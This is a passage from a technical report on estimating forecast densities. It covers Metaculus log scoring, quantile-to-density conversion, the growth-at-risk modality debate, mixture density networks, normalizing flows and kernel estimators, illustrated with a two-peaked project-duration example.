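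For projects with the original supplier, r has a slope of 0.8 up to u = 0.75 and 1.6 beyond it. Multiplying the two parts of the density by these slopes changes the scenario probabilities from 75% and 25% to the correct values, 60% and 40%. The jump in slope at u = 0.75 is barely visible because it falls in the valley, where the density is very low.

Dey and colleagues applied the method to galaxy redshifts and recovered densities with several peaks. The regression must still learn r from a limited number of held-out cases, and it can miss differences between cases that are rare or poorly described by x. The method reduces the problem of averaging over unlike cases but does not guarantee calibration for each individual case.

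### How Metaculus scores continuous forecasts

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects forecasts as CDFs but scores their densities. According to its guide for forecasters, users draw a forecast by combining up to four bell curves with adjustable weights, of which the project's distribution would need only two.

Software that submits forecasts to Metaculus sends the CDF at 201 points across the question's range. According to the API documentation, each value must exceed the previous one by at least 0.00005, and normally by no more than 0.2. The forecast must also assign at least 0.1% probability to outcomes beyond each open end of the range.

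According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score is based on the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome, and higher is better. The density is measured relative to the question's range, so a flat forecast has a density of 1. Metaculus limits peaks to about 35 and adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density, which matches the smallest allowed step (0.00005 × 200 = 0.01). It scores an outcome beyond the range as a yes-or-no event, using the probability the forecast assigned there.

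The added layer makes the log score much less severe. On a question covering durations from 0 to 40 weeks, a forecaster who reports only N(10, sd 1) for a project that takes 20 weeks scores −4.6 with the layer, compared with −47.2 without it. Metaculus still prefers the log score because one of its main aims is to forecast "consequential tail events".

Metaculus shows users two scores derived from this logarithm. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one and ranges from −230 to +183 for continuous questions. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on each question sum to zero. Metaculus averages both scores over the question's lifetime, counting zero for any time before the user's first forecast.

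For people who know only a few percentiles, the API documentation suggests joining them with straight lines on the CDF and adding a small uniform component. If the firm did this with the project's exact 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, spreading the remaining 5% on each side evenly out to 0 and 40 weeks, the density would be a series of steps. It would be about 30 times too high at 14 weeks, but its expected log score (lower is better) would be about 2.71, compared with 2.37 for the true density and 3.05 for the smooth bell curve.

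## Why densities taken from quantiles or distribution functions are bumpy

Joining five exact percentiles with straight lines, as Metaculus suggests, turned the project forecast into a density made of steps. More percentiles would make the steps narrower, but if the percentiles are estimates, the heights of the steps would also become more erratic. Gao and Hastie warn about bumpy densities for this reason.

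### Why taking a slope magnifies errors

Suppose the firm has records of 1,000 past projects like the running example. It can estimate the CDF at y by the share of projects that took at most y weeks. This estimate, the empirical CDF, has no bias, and its variance is

F(y)(1 − F(y)) / n

At 10 weeks, F is 0.3, so the standard error of its estimate is 1.4 percentage points. The firm did not have to choose a bandwidth or any other setting.

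To estimate the density, the firm has to measure how much the CDF rises over some interval and divide by the interval's width. This is the same as counting the projects in one bin of a histogram. For bins centred on 10 weeks, where the true density is 0.239 per week, the errors are:

| Bin width, weeks | Expected projects in bin | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 65% | almost none |
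| 0.1 | 24 | 20% | almost none |
| 1 | 230 | 6% | −4% |
| 3 | 520 | 3% | −28% |

If a bin is 100 times narrower, the typical error in its count is about 10 times smaller. But the count is then divided by a width 100 times smaller, so the error in the density is about 10 times larger. A wide bin reduces this error but understates the peak, because it averages the peak with the lower density on either side.

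No estimator can avoid this problem entirely. Murray Rosenblatt proved that no estimator is unbiased for every continuous density, and *Model-Agnostic Prediction Density Methods* (Tudor, 2026) fills a gap in his proof. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, the only unbiased estimate of an interval's probability is the share of observations inside it. The area under an unbiased density estimate would therefore have to equal this share over every interval. This is impossible because the share jumps whenever an edge of the interval passes an observation, while the area under a curve changes continuously.

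### Choosing the bandwidth

A kernel density estimator uses a smooth bump K of width h instead of a bin. Tudor derives the standard approximations for its errors, which hold when n is large and h is small:

- bias ≈ ½ h² f″(y) ∫ t² K(t) dt
- variance ≈ f(y) ∫ K(t)² dt / (nh)

The second derivative f″ is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so smoothing lowers peaks and fills valleys. Doubling the bandwidth h halves the variance but quadruples the bias. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/5), and it then falls as n^(−4/5). The mean squared error of the empirical CDF falls as 1/n. To cut the typical error to a tenth, the firm would need 100 times as many projects for the CDF and about 316 times as many for the density.

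With 1,000 projects and a bell-shaped kernel, the formulas give a best bandwidth of about 0.26 weeks for estimating the density at 10 weeks, with a bias of about 3% and a random error of about 7%. At the second peak, which is broader and lower, the best bandwidth is 0.56 weeks. An estimator with one bandwidth for the whole curve has to compromise between the two.

It also has to choose the bandwidth without knowing f″. Bernard Silverman's popular rule of thumb uses the spread of the data instead and was designed mainly for densities with one peak. For the project, it gives a bandwidth of about 1.2 weeks, which makes the first peak about 35% too low and the density at 14 weeks nearly eight times too high.

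The shape of the kernel matters much less than the bandwidth. In Tudor's comparison, a bell-shaped kernel needs only about 5% more observations than the theoretically best kernel to reach the same average error. An analyst can therefore get a smooth curve with little loss of accuracy, provided the bandwidth is reasonable.

### What covariates change

With covariates, the estimator also has to average over projects with similar x. Cattaneo, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary Adaptive Local Polynomial Conditional Density Estimators*, analyse an estimator that does this with one bandwidth h in every direction. In its standard form for densities, the squared bias is proportional to h⁴ and the variance to 1/(nh^(1+d)), where d is the number of covariates. Balancing the two gives a squared error of

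n^(−4/(5+d))

Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches the best rate any estimator can guarantee over the whole range of outcomes and covariates for densities this smooth.

Estimating the CDF at a single threshold, as in distribution regression, requires averaging over x but not over y, so the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ) and the squared error to

n^(−4/(4+d))

Estimating a density instead of a CDF therefore slows convergence exactly as much as adding a covariate. The slowdown is large with few covariates and becomes small as their number grows. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, which also differ between the two problems.

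| Covariates | Density | CDF | Ratio of squared errors at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−1.00) | 6.3 |
| 1 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.80) | 3.4 |
| 2 | n^(−0.57) | n^(−0.67) | 2.4 |
| 5 | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.44) | 1.5 |
| 10 | n^(−0.27) | n^(−0.29) | 1.2 |

The ratio shrinks because the CDF becomes nearly as hard to estimate as the density. These rates also assume no known form for how the distribution depends on x. If the quantiles are linear in the covariates, the squared error of each estimated quantile falls as 1/n, however many covariates there are. Going from quantiles to a density then loses as much accuracy as it does without covariates.

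### Too few quantiles or too many

When a forecaster converts quantiles to a density, the spacing of the levels acts as the bandwidth. The project's nine deciles are too far apart. Straight lines between them on the CDF give these heights in the middle of the distribution:

| Weeks | Converted density | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 to 11.0 | 0.186 | falls from 0.218 to 0.150 |
| 11.0 to 13.4 | 0.041 | falls from 0.150 to 0.001 |
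| 13.4 to 18.7 | 0.019 | rises from 0.001 to 0.064 |
| 18.7 to 20.0 | 0.074 | rises from 0.064 to 0.080 |

The deciles are exact, so noise does not explain the twentyfold error at 14 weeks or the jump at 18.7 weeks to almost four times the previous height.

Spacing the quantile levels more closely removes these steps but adds noise. If the firm estimates its quantiles from 1,000 projects, there are about 100 projects between neighbouring deciles, and the height of each step has a random error of about 10%. With 19 levels, from 5% to 95%, the error is 14%. With 99 levels, only 10 projects separate neighbouring quantiles and the error is 32%. The errors in neighbouring steps are almost unrelated, so the density zigzags.

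Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023) measured both effects in simulations in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*. They estimated quantiles without covariates, joined them with straight lines on the CDF and added normal tails. The distance in the table is the expected loss in log score compared with the true density, using 100 observations. The last two columns show how often a test wrongly found more than one mode when the data were normally distributed.

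| Quantile levels | Distance, normal data | Distance, two-peaked data | False modes, 25 observations | False modes, 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 29% | 30% |
| 19 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 34% | 12% |
| 99 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 65% | 32% |

In normally distributed data with 250 observations, the test found no false modes with 19 or 99 quantile levels. With four levels, it found false modes 23% of the time, because the steps can look like modes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an intermediate number of levels, such as 19.

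Crossing quantiles make the noise worse. In the earlier example of two crossing lines, sorting improved both quantiles but left the 30% of probability between them in an interval of 0.7 weeks instead of the correct 1.1. The density there is therefore about 1.6 times too high. Isotonic regression would turn that 30% into a point mass.

### Ways to smooth the result

#### Monotone cubic curves

A monotone cubic spline can join the quantiles with a curve instead of straight lines. It passes through every quantile, never decreases and has a continuous slope, so the density has no jumps. Using it assumes that the CDF bends gently between the quantiles.

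That assumption fails badly for the project. One common version of the spline sets the slope at each quantile to a weighted harmonic mean of the straight-line slopes on either side. Applied to the exact deciles, it gives a density at 14 weeks about 22 times too high, slightly worse than straight lines do. The CDF looks smooth, but its slope, which is the density, has five peaks between weeks 9 and 20, while the true density has only two. The five peaks are at about 9.9, 10.1, 10.6, 13.4 and 19.6 weeks, and most of them are small.

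*Reconstruct a Distribution from a Collection of Quantiles* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) documents the R package distfromq, which interpolates between quantiles with a monotone cubic spline. Inverting the spline sometimes caused numerical problems, so by default the package evaluates it at 20 extra points between neighbouring quantiles and joins these with straight lines. The resulting density is a fine histogram, and users have to turn this step off to get a continuous one. The package treats repeated quantiles as a point mass, which suits outcomes such as rainfall but could also create a point mass from an accidental tie.

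#### Kernel smoothing

Another approach is to simulate outcomes by drawing random levels u between 0 and 1 and evaluating Q(u|x) at each, then smooth the outcomes with a kernel density estimator. This assumes that the true density has no important features narrower than the bandwidth.

Simulation can also make an automatic bandwidth too small. With a million draws from quantiles based on 1,000 observations, a rule based on n^(−1/5) would choose a bandwidth only a quarter as wide as for the original sample, and errors in the quantiles would remain in the density as if they were real features. Smoothing can't recover missing information either. If the draws come from linear interpolation between the project's deciles, a kernel with a bandwidth of 0.26 weeks still gives a density of 0.019 at 14 weeks.

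The estimator that Cattaneo and colleagues propose smooths an estimated CDF directly. As the documentation of their R package, *lpcde* (2022), explains, it works in two steps:

1. Estimate the CDF by regressing the indicator of Y ≤ y on the covariates, using cases with similar x. The result usually jumps as y changes.
2. Fit a polynomial in y to these CDF values near the point of interest, and use its slope as the density.

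The polynomial estimate avoids the bias that an ordinary kernel estimate has near the edge of the possible outcomes, but its basic form can be negative in places and may not integrate to 1. Cattaneo and colleagues give a modified version that corrects both problems.

Smoothing can also disturb calibration. Tudor starts from conformal predictive distributions, whose PIT values are uniform on average by construction, and finds that differencing the distributions gives noisy densities. A Gaussian filter produced the smoothest densities and changed the PIT values only moderately in tests, but Tudor does not prove a limit on the change. Quantile-matching leaves the density rougher but has a proven limit. On simulated house prices, it did better than the competing methods on several measures, including the error in the average outcome within each tail.

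#### Parametric families

A forecaster can instead choose a family of distributions and find the member whose quantiles are closest to the estimated ones. The density is then as smooth as the densities in that family, even if the estimated quantiles are noisy, but it can only take shapes the family allows. The shifted lognormal curve in the earlier example matched three of the project's percentiles exactly but could have only one peak.

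Quantile-parameterised distributions are families whose parameters follow directly from a few quantiles. A well-known one is the metalog, which Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016. With three terms, its quantile function is

Q(u) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − 0.5)L, where L = ln(u / (1 − u))

Three quantiles give three linear equations for the coefficients, so fitting requires no search. The density is 1/Q′(u), which is smooth wherever Q′(u) is positive, but the equations do not guarantee that Q′(u) is positive everywhere. For the project's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the solution is a₁ = 10.97, a₂ = 2.80 and a₃ = 4.81, and Q′(0.1) is about −0.8. The quantile function would decrease there, so no valid three-term metalog has these percentiles. More terms allow more skewness and more peaks, but the analyst still has to check that Q′ is positive at every level.

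Some researchers want only the location of the highest peak. *On Estimation of Conditional Modes Using Multiple Quantile Regressions* (2017) estimates it from many quantile regressions instead of a kernel density, and reports smaller errors on test data than existing methods. The highest peak is where neighbouring quantiles are closest together, so noise in the gaps between quantiles can still move the estimate.

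#### Separate tails

All these interpolation methods stop at the outermost quantiles, so the tails need a separate model. distfromq uses normal tails by default, and Mitchell and colleagues fit a normal distribution through the two outermost quantiles on each side. For the project's deciles, this gives a 99th percentile of 24.6 weeks, close to the true 23.9. With the better supplier, it gives 19.7 weeks instead of the true 22.6, and the density falls steadily from week 13.7, so the small peak at 20 weeks disappears. A tail model is reliable only if the true density has no new features, such as another peak, beyond the last quantile.

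The choice of tail can also affect the scores, especially the log score. In Mitchell and colleagues' forecasts of US economic growth one quarter ahead, the average log score was 2.44 with Gumbel tails, 2.47 with normal tails and 3.29 with Student-t tails, while the CRPS was between 1.26 and 1.29 with every tail they tried. They nevertheless describe their results for US growth as robust to the choice of tail.

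### The growth-at-risk dispute

Economists have argued about these conversions in forecasts of economic growth. In *Vulnerable Growth* (2019), Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone used quantile regression to forecast US GDP growth over the next quarter and the next year from current growth and the National Financial Conditions Index. The index combines measures of credit quality, risk and leverage, and is higher when financial conditions are tighter.

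*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarises their main finding, that the lower quantiles of future growth vary a great deal over time and fall when financial conditions tighten, while the upper quantiles are stable. The slopes in both tails differed from the ordinary regression slope at the 10% significance level. Policymakers can use such a model to track growth at risk, a low quantile of the growth forecast that shows how bad a plausible downturn would be.

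Adrian and colleagues obtained a full density by fitting a skewed t distribution to the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of each forecast. The distribution has four parameters, for location, scale, skewness and tail thickness, so four quantiles are just enough to determine them. It can be skewed in either direction but has only one mode. The International Monetary Fund adopted the two-step method for monitoring risks in other countries, and *FARS* (2025), an R package for economic scenarios, fits a similar distribution to five quantiles.

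#### Several modes from the same regressions

Mitchell and colleagues used the same data, covariates and regression model but did not fit a skewed t distribution. They estimated 19 quantiles instead of four, sorted any that crossed, joined them with straight lines on the CDF and added normal tails.

The main finding of *Vulnerable Growth* still held: average growth in the worst 5% of each forecast was nearly the same under both methods and varied much more over time than average growth in the best 5%. Between these tails, the densities had different shapes. For quarters in 2008, during the financial crisis, the new densities had several modes, while the skewed t densities had one mode and a long lower tail. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that changes in the number of modes, rather than in skewness, are the main feature of growth forecasts over the business cycle.

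To check this, they tested each quarter's forecast density for a single mode using a calibrated version of the dip test, which is based on the distance between a CDF and the nearest CDF with one mode. Over 1973–2015, the test rejected a single mode far more often when the model included financial conditions than when it used only past growth, and most often in recessions.

#### Whether the modes are real

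The test shows that the fitted densities have several modes, but it can't show directly that the true densities do, because each quarter has only one growth figure. The simulations are somewhat reassuring, since false modes were rare with 19 quantile levels except in very small samples, and the growth data cover 172 quarters. The fitted densities also looked the same with 99 levels.

However, the simulated regressions had no covariates, while recessions tend to come with extreme values of the financial index. In an ordinary regression with one covariate, the variance of the fitted line is ten times as large three standard deviations from the covariate's mean as it is at the mean. At that distance, 172 quarters give about the same precision as 17 observations without a covariate. In the simulations, samples of 25 observations produced false modes about a third of the time. The comparison is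 rough because errors at neighbouring quantile levels tend to move together.

Small errors in the slopes can create modes in this situation. Suppose three neighbouring quantiles, at levels five percentage points apart, are spaced 0.5 points of growth apart when the index is at its mean. The density is then 0.1 in both gaps. If one gap shrinks by 0.1 for each unit of the index and the other widens by 0.1, then at an index value of 3 the gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, and the densities are 0.25 and 0.06. The density, which was flat, now has a sharp step. With 19 lines, several such steps can look like peaks.

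If the index had the same slope at every quantile, tighter conditions would shift the density without changing its shape. *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions* (2026) proposes a way to test this over a whole range of quantiles at once.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss other studies that provide some support for the modes. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone themselves found in 2021, using kernel methods, that the forecast density is roughly normal in ordinary periods and has several modes when financial conditions are tight. The estimator is different, but the evidence comes from the same few US recessions. Their theoretical explanation is that limits on borrowing by financial firms bind only some of the time. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan found several modes around business-cycle turning points in densities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.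 But these are combined densities, and combining forecasts that disagree can produce extra peaks.

Other results suggest caution about detailed shapes. The evidence for several modes in 2008 was weaker in forecasts that used only past data. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the index with separate global and financial factors, they got more accurate forecasts and more symmetric densities in recessions, although some evidence of several modes remained. The 2020 study by Plagborg-Møller and colleagues that introduced those factors found that the data determine only the lower moments of the growth density well, such as its mean and variance. The skewness and kurtosis of the fitted skewed t also became far more extreme when Mitchell and colleagues replaced an approximation in the original code with an exact calculation.

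Forecast scores do not settle the question. The next table gives average scores for 1993–2015, where lower is better. The last row is for Bayesian quantile regressions that shrink the coefficients towards zero.

| Method | Log score, next quarter | CRPS, next quarter | Log score, next year | CRPS, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed t | 2.24 | 1.27 | 2.02 | 0.98 |
| Straight-line CDF | 2.47 | 1.26 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
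| Straight-line CDF, Bayesian | 2.23 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 0.96 |

None of the differences from the skewed t is statistically significant, and forecasting failures during the financial crisis dominate the log scores. Periods with several modes are rare and short, so even a method that predicted them perfectly would gain little on average. Without the skewed t, the regressions imply several modes in recessions, but a few recessions with one growth figure per quarter provide too little data to confirm that the true distribution of growth has them.

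## Parametric, mixture, flow and kernel estimators

Mitchell and colleagues estimated quantiles first, then converted them to a density. Other estimators start from a formula for the density and fit it to the data. The result is usually smooth in y, even with few observations, because the formula is smooth. But some formulas allow too few shapes, and others allow unwanted ones, such as very narrow spikes.

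### Parametric distributional regression

An ordinary regression lets the mean depend on the covariates. Parametric distributional regression chooses a family of distributions and lets all of its parameters depend on them. With the normal family, the parameters are the mean μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x). The analyst fits them by minimising the total log score over n past cases:

Σ [ ln σ(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / (2σ(xᵢ)²) ] + (n/2) ln 2π

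The term ln σ rewards narrow forecasts, and the squared error, measured relative to σ, penalises misses. The model is called heteroscedastic because the spread varies with x. If σ is constant, the best μ(x) is the ordinary least squares fit.

The best-known general version is GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape), which Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced in 2005. Its original form has up to four parameters, often for location, scale, skewness and tail thickness. As *Regularized Regression by Composition* (2026) sets out, each parameter θₖ has its own equation:

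gₖ(θₖ(x)) = βₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ(xⱼ)

Each sₖⱼ is a smooth function of one covariate, and gₖ is a link function. For example, a logarithmic link keeps σ positive.

#### Boosted trees

NGBoost replaces the smooth curves with boosted decision trees, which it adds one after another to correct the errors so far. Duan, Avati and colleagues (2019), in *NGBoost*, describe the procedure:

1. Fit one distribution to all outcomes, ignoring the covariates.
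2. For each case, calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the score.
3. Fit one tree per parameter to predict these values from the covariates.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeat from step 2.

The user chooses the family and the score (the log score or the CRPS). The "NG" stands for natural gradient, a correction to step 2. Suppose the starting forecast is a normal curve with a mean of 14 weeks and a variance of 26.2, and one project took 10 weeks. The ordinary gradient of the log score is (μ − y)/σ² = 0.15 for the mean and 1 − (y − μ)²/σ² = 0.39 for ln σ. The mean is four weeks too high, yet a gradient step would move it less than ln σ. Measuring in days instead of weeks would make the mean's steps 49 times smaller relative to the distance it has to cover.

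The natural gradient is 4 for the mean and 0.19 for ln σ, and its steps do not depend on the units. Duan and colleagues show that with the ordinary gradient, cases near the starting mean dominate training, so the model overfits them and underfits the others.

*XGBoostLSS* (2019) combines GAMLSS with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) explains that XGBoostLSS runs a sequence of boosting steps for each parameter of the distribution.

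#### What one peak cannot represent

The family determines how smooth the density is in y. A normal density has derivatives of every order, whatever μ(x) and σ(x) are, but a Laplace density, which NGBoost also supports, has a corner at its peak.

The family also limits the possible shapes. A density with one peak rises up to the peak and falls after it, so it must give weeks 13 to 15 at least as much probability as weeks 9 to 11 or weeks 19 to 21, whichever is less likely. In the project's true distribution, the probabilities of these three periods are:

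- weeks 9 to 11: 41%
- weeks 13 to 15: 0.3%
- weeks 19 to 21: 15%

A single-peaked forecast that assigns the correct probabilities to weeks 9 to 11 and 19 to 21 therefore gives the valley a probability of at least 15%, nearly 50 times the correct value. More data cannot fix this, and neither can extra parameters for skewness or tail thickness as long as every density in the family has one peak.

An additional covariate could fix this. If the firm knew in advance whether the parts would be late, the normal family would be exactly right, with a mean of 10 or 20 weeks and a standard deviation of 1 or 2. Without that covariate, the analyst needs a family that allows more than one peak, such as a mixture. The choice of family therefore depends on whether the outcome has one peak given the covariates, which the analyst cannot tell from a histogram of all outcomes.

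### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, is a neural network that takes x as input and outputs the weights, means and widths of K normal curves:

f(y|x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ(x))

The network's last layer keeps the weights and widths positive and makes the weights sum to 1. Training minimises the log score. The density is a weighted sum of bell curves, so it has derivatives of every order in y. The project's distribution needs only two components (K = 2), and the better supplier changes only their weights.

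A mixture's predicted density depends on which of its parameters vary with x. *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models* (Brachem and Kneib, 2026) compares its method with a Bayesian mixture in which only the means depend on x. With three components weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, such a model could imitate the better supplier by moving the mean of the 0.3 component from 20 weeks to 10 as the chance of punctual parts rises from 60% to 90%. But if that mean moves linearly, it is at 15 weeks when the chance is 75%, which creates a false peak in the valley between 10 and 20 weeks.

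#### How a component collapses

The log score of a mixture has no minimum. Suppose the firm has 1,000 projects like the running example, and a mixture already matches the true density. Now add a third component with a weight of 0.001, centred exactly on one project that took 10 weeks. Taking this weight from the other two components worsens the total log score by about 1. At the chosen project, the new component adds

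0.001 × 0.399 / σ₃

to the density, which was 0.239. Once σ₃ is below about 0.001 weeks, or ten minutes, the improvement at this one project exceeds the loss at the other 999. Each further tenfold cut in σ₃ improves the total by roughly 2 more, without limit. The other two components still cover the remaining projects, so nothing pushes σ₃ back up.

With a standard deviation of one minute, the spike makes the density at 10 weeks about 18 times too high, although it holds only 0.1% of the probability. The CDF barely changes, and the density still has derivatives of every order.

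A single normal curve can also collapse this way if μ(x) passes exactly through an observation and σ(x) can shrink at that point alone. This is unlikely with simple equations for μ and σ, but a large network can do it at many training cases. Rounded outcomes make the problem worse because one spike can match many projects at once. Repeated zeros have the same effect in time-series models.

Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They used 282 million views from one platform to predict how long users watch short videos. The table shows the share of predicted normal components with a standard deviation below 0.18 seconds.

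| Model | K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 9 | K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mixture network | 9% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Redesigned network | 0% | 0% | 11% | 48% |
| Redesigned network with variance penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gulevskaia and colleagues did not use the log score to choose between models, because they found it unreliable when components collapse.

#### Cures

The simplest remedy is a lower bound on every σₖ, which limits the height of any spike. Using fewer components also helps, as the table shows, and often has little effect on accuracy. He and Zhang tried two, four, six and eight components on stock returns, and CRPS varied less across these choices than across training runs with different random seeds.

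Starting values matter too. Gulevskaia and colleagues space the initial means evenly and begin with wide components. Without this initialization, their model ranked 68% of pairs of views correctly instead of 72%, the largest drop from any change they tested.

Their variance penalty compares each component's variance with s², the variance of watch times for videos of similar length:

½ [ σₖ²/s² − ln(σₖ²/s²) − 1 ]

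The penalty is zero when σₖ = s and grows without limit as σₖ shrinks. The penalty and the reward for a spike both grow logarithmically, so whether the penalty prevents a spike depends on its weight. They average the penalty over the K components and multiply it by 0.1. With 12 components, the penalty outweighs the reward for a component that is narrow at every case only if that component hits fewer than about one observation in 120. A component that is narrow at a single training case could still improve the training objective without limit, although none of their components collapsed in the tests. A floor on σₖ rules this out.

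For mixtures without covariates, *Stochastic First-Order Learning for Large-Scale Flexibly Tied Gaussian Mixture Model* (2022) puts prior distributions on the variances and the weights. The prior on the weights addresses a different failure, in which a component's weight falls to zero.

Components can also duplicate each other. In the earlier watch-time network, several normal curves often merged into one, so the forecasts looked nearly the same however many components the model had. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) reports that such networks lose modes even with special regularisation. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) attributes slow training and lost modes to the plain log score. Training with its alternative objective and natural gradients converged up to ten times faster.

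### Transformation models and normalizing flows

Instead of adding curves together, an estimator can bend the outcome axis until the distribution becomes a standard normal. Let h(y|x) be a function that increases with y, and assume that h(Y|x) is standard normal. Then

F(y|x) = Φ(h(y|x))

and differentiating with respect to y gives

f(y|x) = φ(h(y|x)) h′(y|x)

where φ is the standard normal density and h′ is the slope of h in y. Statisticians call this a conditional transformation model. Machine learning researchers call it a conditional normalizing flow, usually when a neural network produces h.

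For any continuous distribution with an increasing CDF, a suitable h exists, namely Φ⁻¹(F(y|x)). For the project, h rises by 2.4 between weeks 8 and 12 but by only 0.06 between weeks 12 and 16, then climbs again. The density has its peaks where h is steep and the valley where h is nearly flat.

Apart from a constant, the log score for one case is

½ h(y|x)² − ln h′(y|x)

Minimising it pulls the transformed outcomes towards zero while keeping h steep wherever there are observations. If h is flexible enough to become arbitrarily steep at one observation, the second term can fall without limit and the density spikes there, as it does when a mixture component collapses.

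#### Models with polynomials and splines

Many transformation models build h from Bernstein polynomials, smooth basis curves for which increasing coefficients guarantee an increasing h. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) shows that order 6 is enough to transform the two-peaked Old Faithful data into a simple distribution with one peak. *Multivariate Conditional Transformation Models* (2019) notes that polynomials of sufficiently high order can approximate any continuous function on an interval.

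The simplest way to include covariates, which *Most Likely Transformations* (2015) treats as a special case, is to let them shift h up or down:

h(y|x) = h₀(y) + s(x)

This is too restrictive for the firm. Matching the better supplier's 90% chance of finishing within 14 weeks requires a shift of 1.03. The same shift gives a 69% chance of finishing within 10 weeks, but the true chance is 45%. The scenario probabilities can change while the scenarios stay the same only if the shape of h depends on x.

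Brachem and Kneib allow this while keeping the mean and standard deviation easy to interpret. Their model is

Y = μ(x) + σ(x) R

where R always has mean 0 and variance 1, and a transformation with typically 5 to 20 coefficients determines its shape. The coefficients can depend on x, and a penalty pulls them towards values that make R normal unless the data support another shape. An earlier version, by Brachem, Wiemann and Kneib (2024), in *Bayesian Penalized Transformation Models*, uses one shape for all cases. It therefore cannot distinguish two groups that have the same mean and variance but different numbers of peaks.

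In simulations, the newer model recovered a distribution that went from skewed to two-peaked as a covariate changed. When the data came from a mixture that the model could not represent exactly, both it and the Bayesian mixture missed fine features, and the intervals from all the models tested were too narrow.

#### Rational-quadratic splines

*Neural Spline Flows* (Durkan, Bekasov and colleagues, 2019) proposes a now common form of h for neural networks. It divides a fixed range of y into K bins. The network outputs 3K − 1 numbers, which determine the width of each bin, the rise of h across it and the slope of h at each of the K − 1 interior boundaries, or knots. Outside the range, h is a straight line with slope 1.

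Suppose one bin runs from a to b, h rises from A to B across it, and the slopes at its ends are d₀ and d₁. Write r = (y − a)/(b − a) for the position within the bin and s = (B − A)/(b − a) for the average slope. Then

h(y) = A + (B − A) × [s r² + d₀ r(1 − r)] / [s + (d₀ + d₁ − 2s) r(1 − r)]

This ratio of two quadratics passes through both endpoints with the right slopes and always increases if s, d₀ and d₁ are positive. Inverting it only requires solving a quadratic equation, so quantiles and random draws are easy to compute.

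The splines are flexible enough to overfit. Durkan and colleagues used 128 bins to fit two-dimensional densities with potentially hundreds of modes. The same flexibility can create false modes, and the neural network method that produced false peaks in Izbicki and Rodrigues's simulation was a flow of this type. Limiting the number of bins can reduce the problem. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses only 4 bins for up to 30 observations and 9 bins for 91 to 100.

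#### How smooth h has to be

The density contains the slope of h, so it has one fewer continuous derivative than h does. Differentiating the density gives

f′ = φ(h) [h″ − h (h′)²]

A rational-quadratic spline has a continuous slope h′, but its second derivative h″ can jump at a knot. When it does, the density is still continuous but has a corner there. Suppose h(y) = y to the left of zero, and the bin to the right has a width of 1, an average slope of 2 and a slope of 1 at both ends. At zero, h″ jumps from 0 to 4, and the slope of the density jumps from 0 to 1.6.

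| Form of h | Resulting density |
|---|---|
| Straight lines between knots | steps |
| Rational-quadratic spline | continuous, with corners at knots |
| Cubic spline with continuous h″ | smooth, with a continuous slope |
| Bernstein polynomial | derivatives of every order within its range |

Brachem and Kneib use a cubic spline and join it to straight tails so that h″ is also continuous at the joins. By this report's definition, their density is smooth, unlike that of a rational-quadratic flow.

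Corners in a density matter in physics, where the slope of the log density represents the force on an atom. Köhler, Krämer and Noé (2021), in *Smooth Normalizing Flows*, fitted a rational-quadratic flow and an infinitely smooth one to the same artificial data. Both matched the density well, but the forces from the rational-quadratic flow had extreme outliers. The smooth flow has no formula for its inverse, so each value has to be found numerically. Repeatedly halving an interval takes about 20 steps to reach an accuracy of one in a million.

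A corner in a density does little harm in most forecasts, because it barely affects the probability of any interval. A firm planning a project, for example, needs to know the number and size of the peaks far more than the slope of the log density.

### Kernel conditional density estimation

Kernel estimators assume no family and train no network. They estimate the joint density of x and y, then divide it by an estimate of the density of x. Holmes, Gray and Isbell (2012), in *Fast Nonparametric Conditional Density Estimation*, give the standard formula, which goes back to Rosenblatt in 1969. With b_y and b_x for the bandwidths,

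f̂(y|x) = Σᵢ K(y − yᵢ; b_y) K(‖x − xᵢ‖; b_x) / Σᵢ K(‖x − xᵢ‖; b_x)

Each past case contributes a bump, called a kernel, centred at its outcome yᵢ and weighted by how close its covariates are to x. The kernel's shape determines how smooth the density is in y. A Gaussian kernel gives a density with derivatives of every order, while the Epanechnikov kernel that Holmes and colleagues use, an upside-down parabola, gives a density with corners where each parabola ends.

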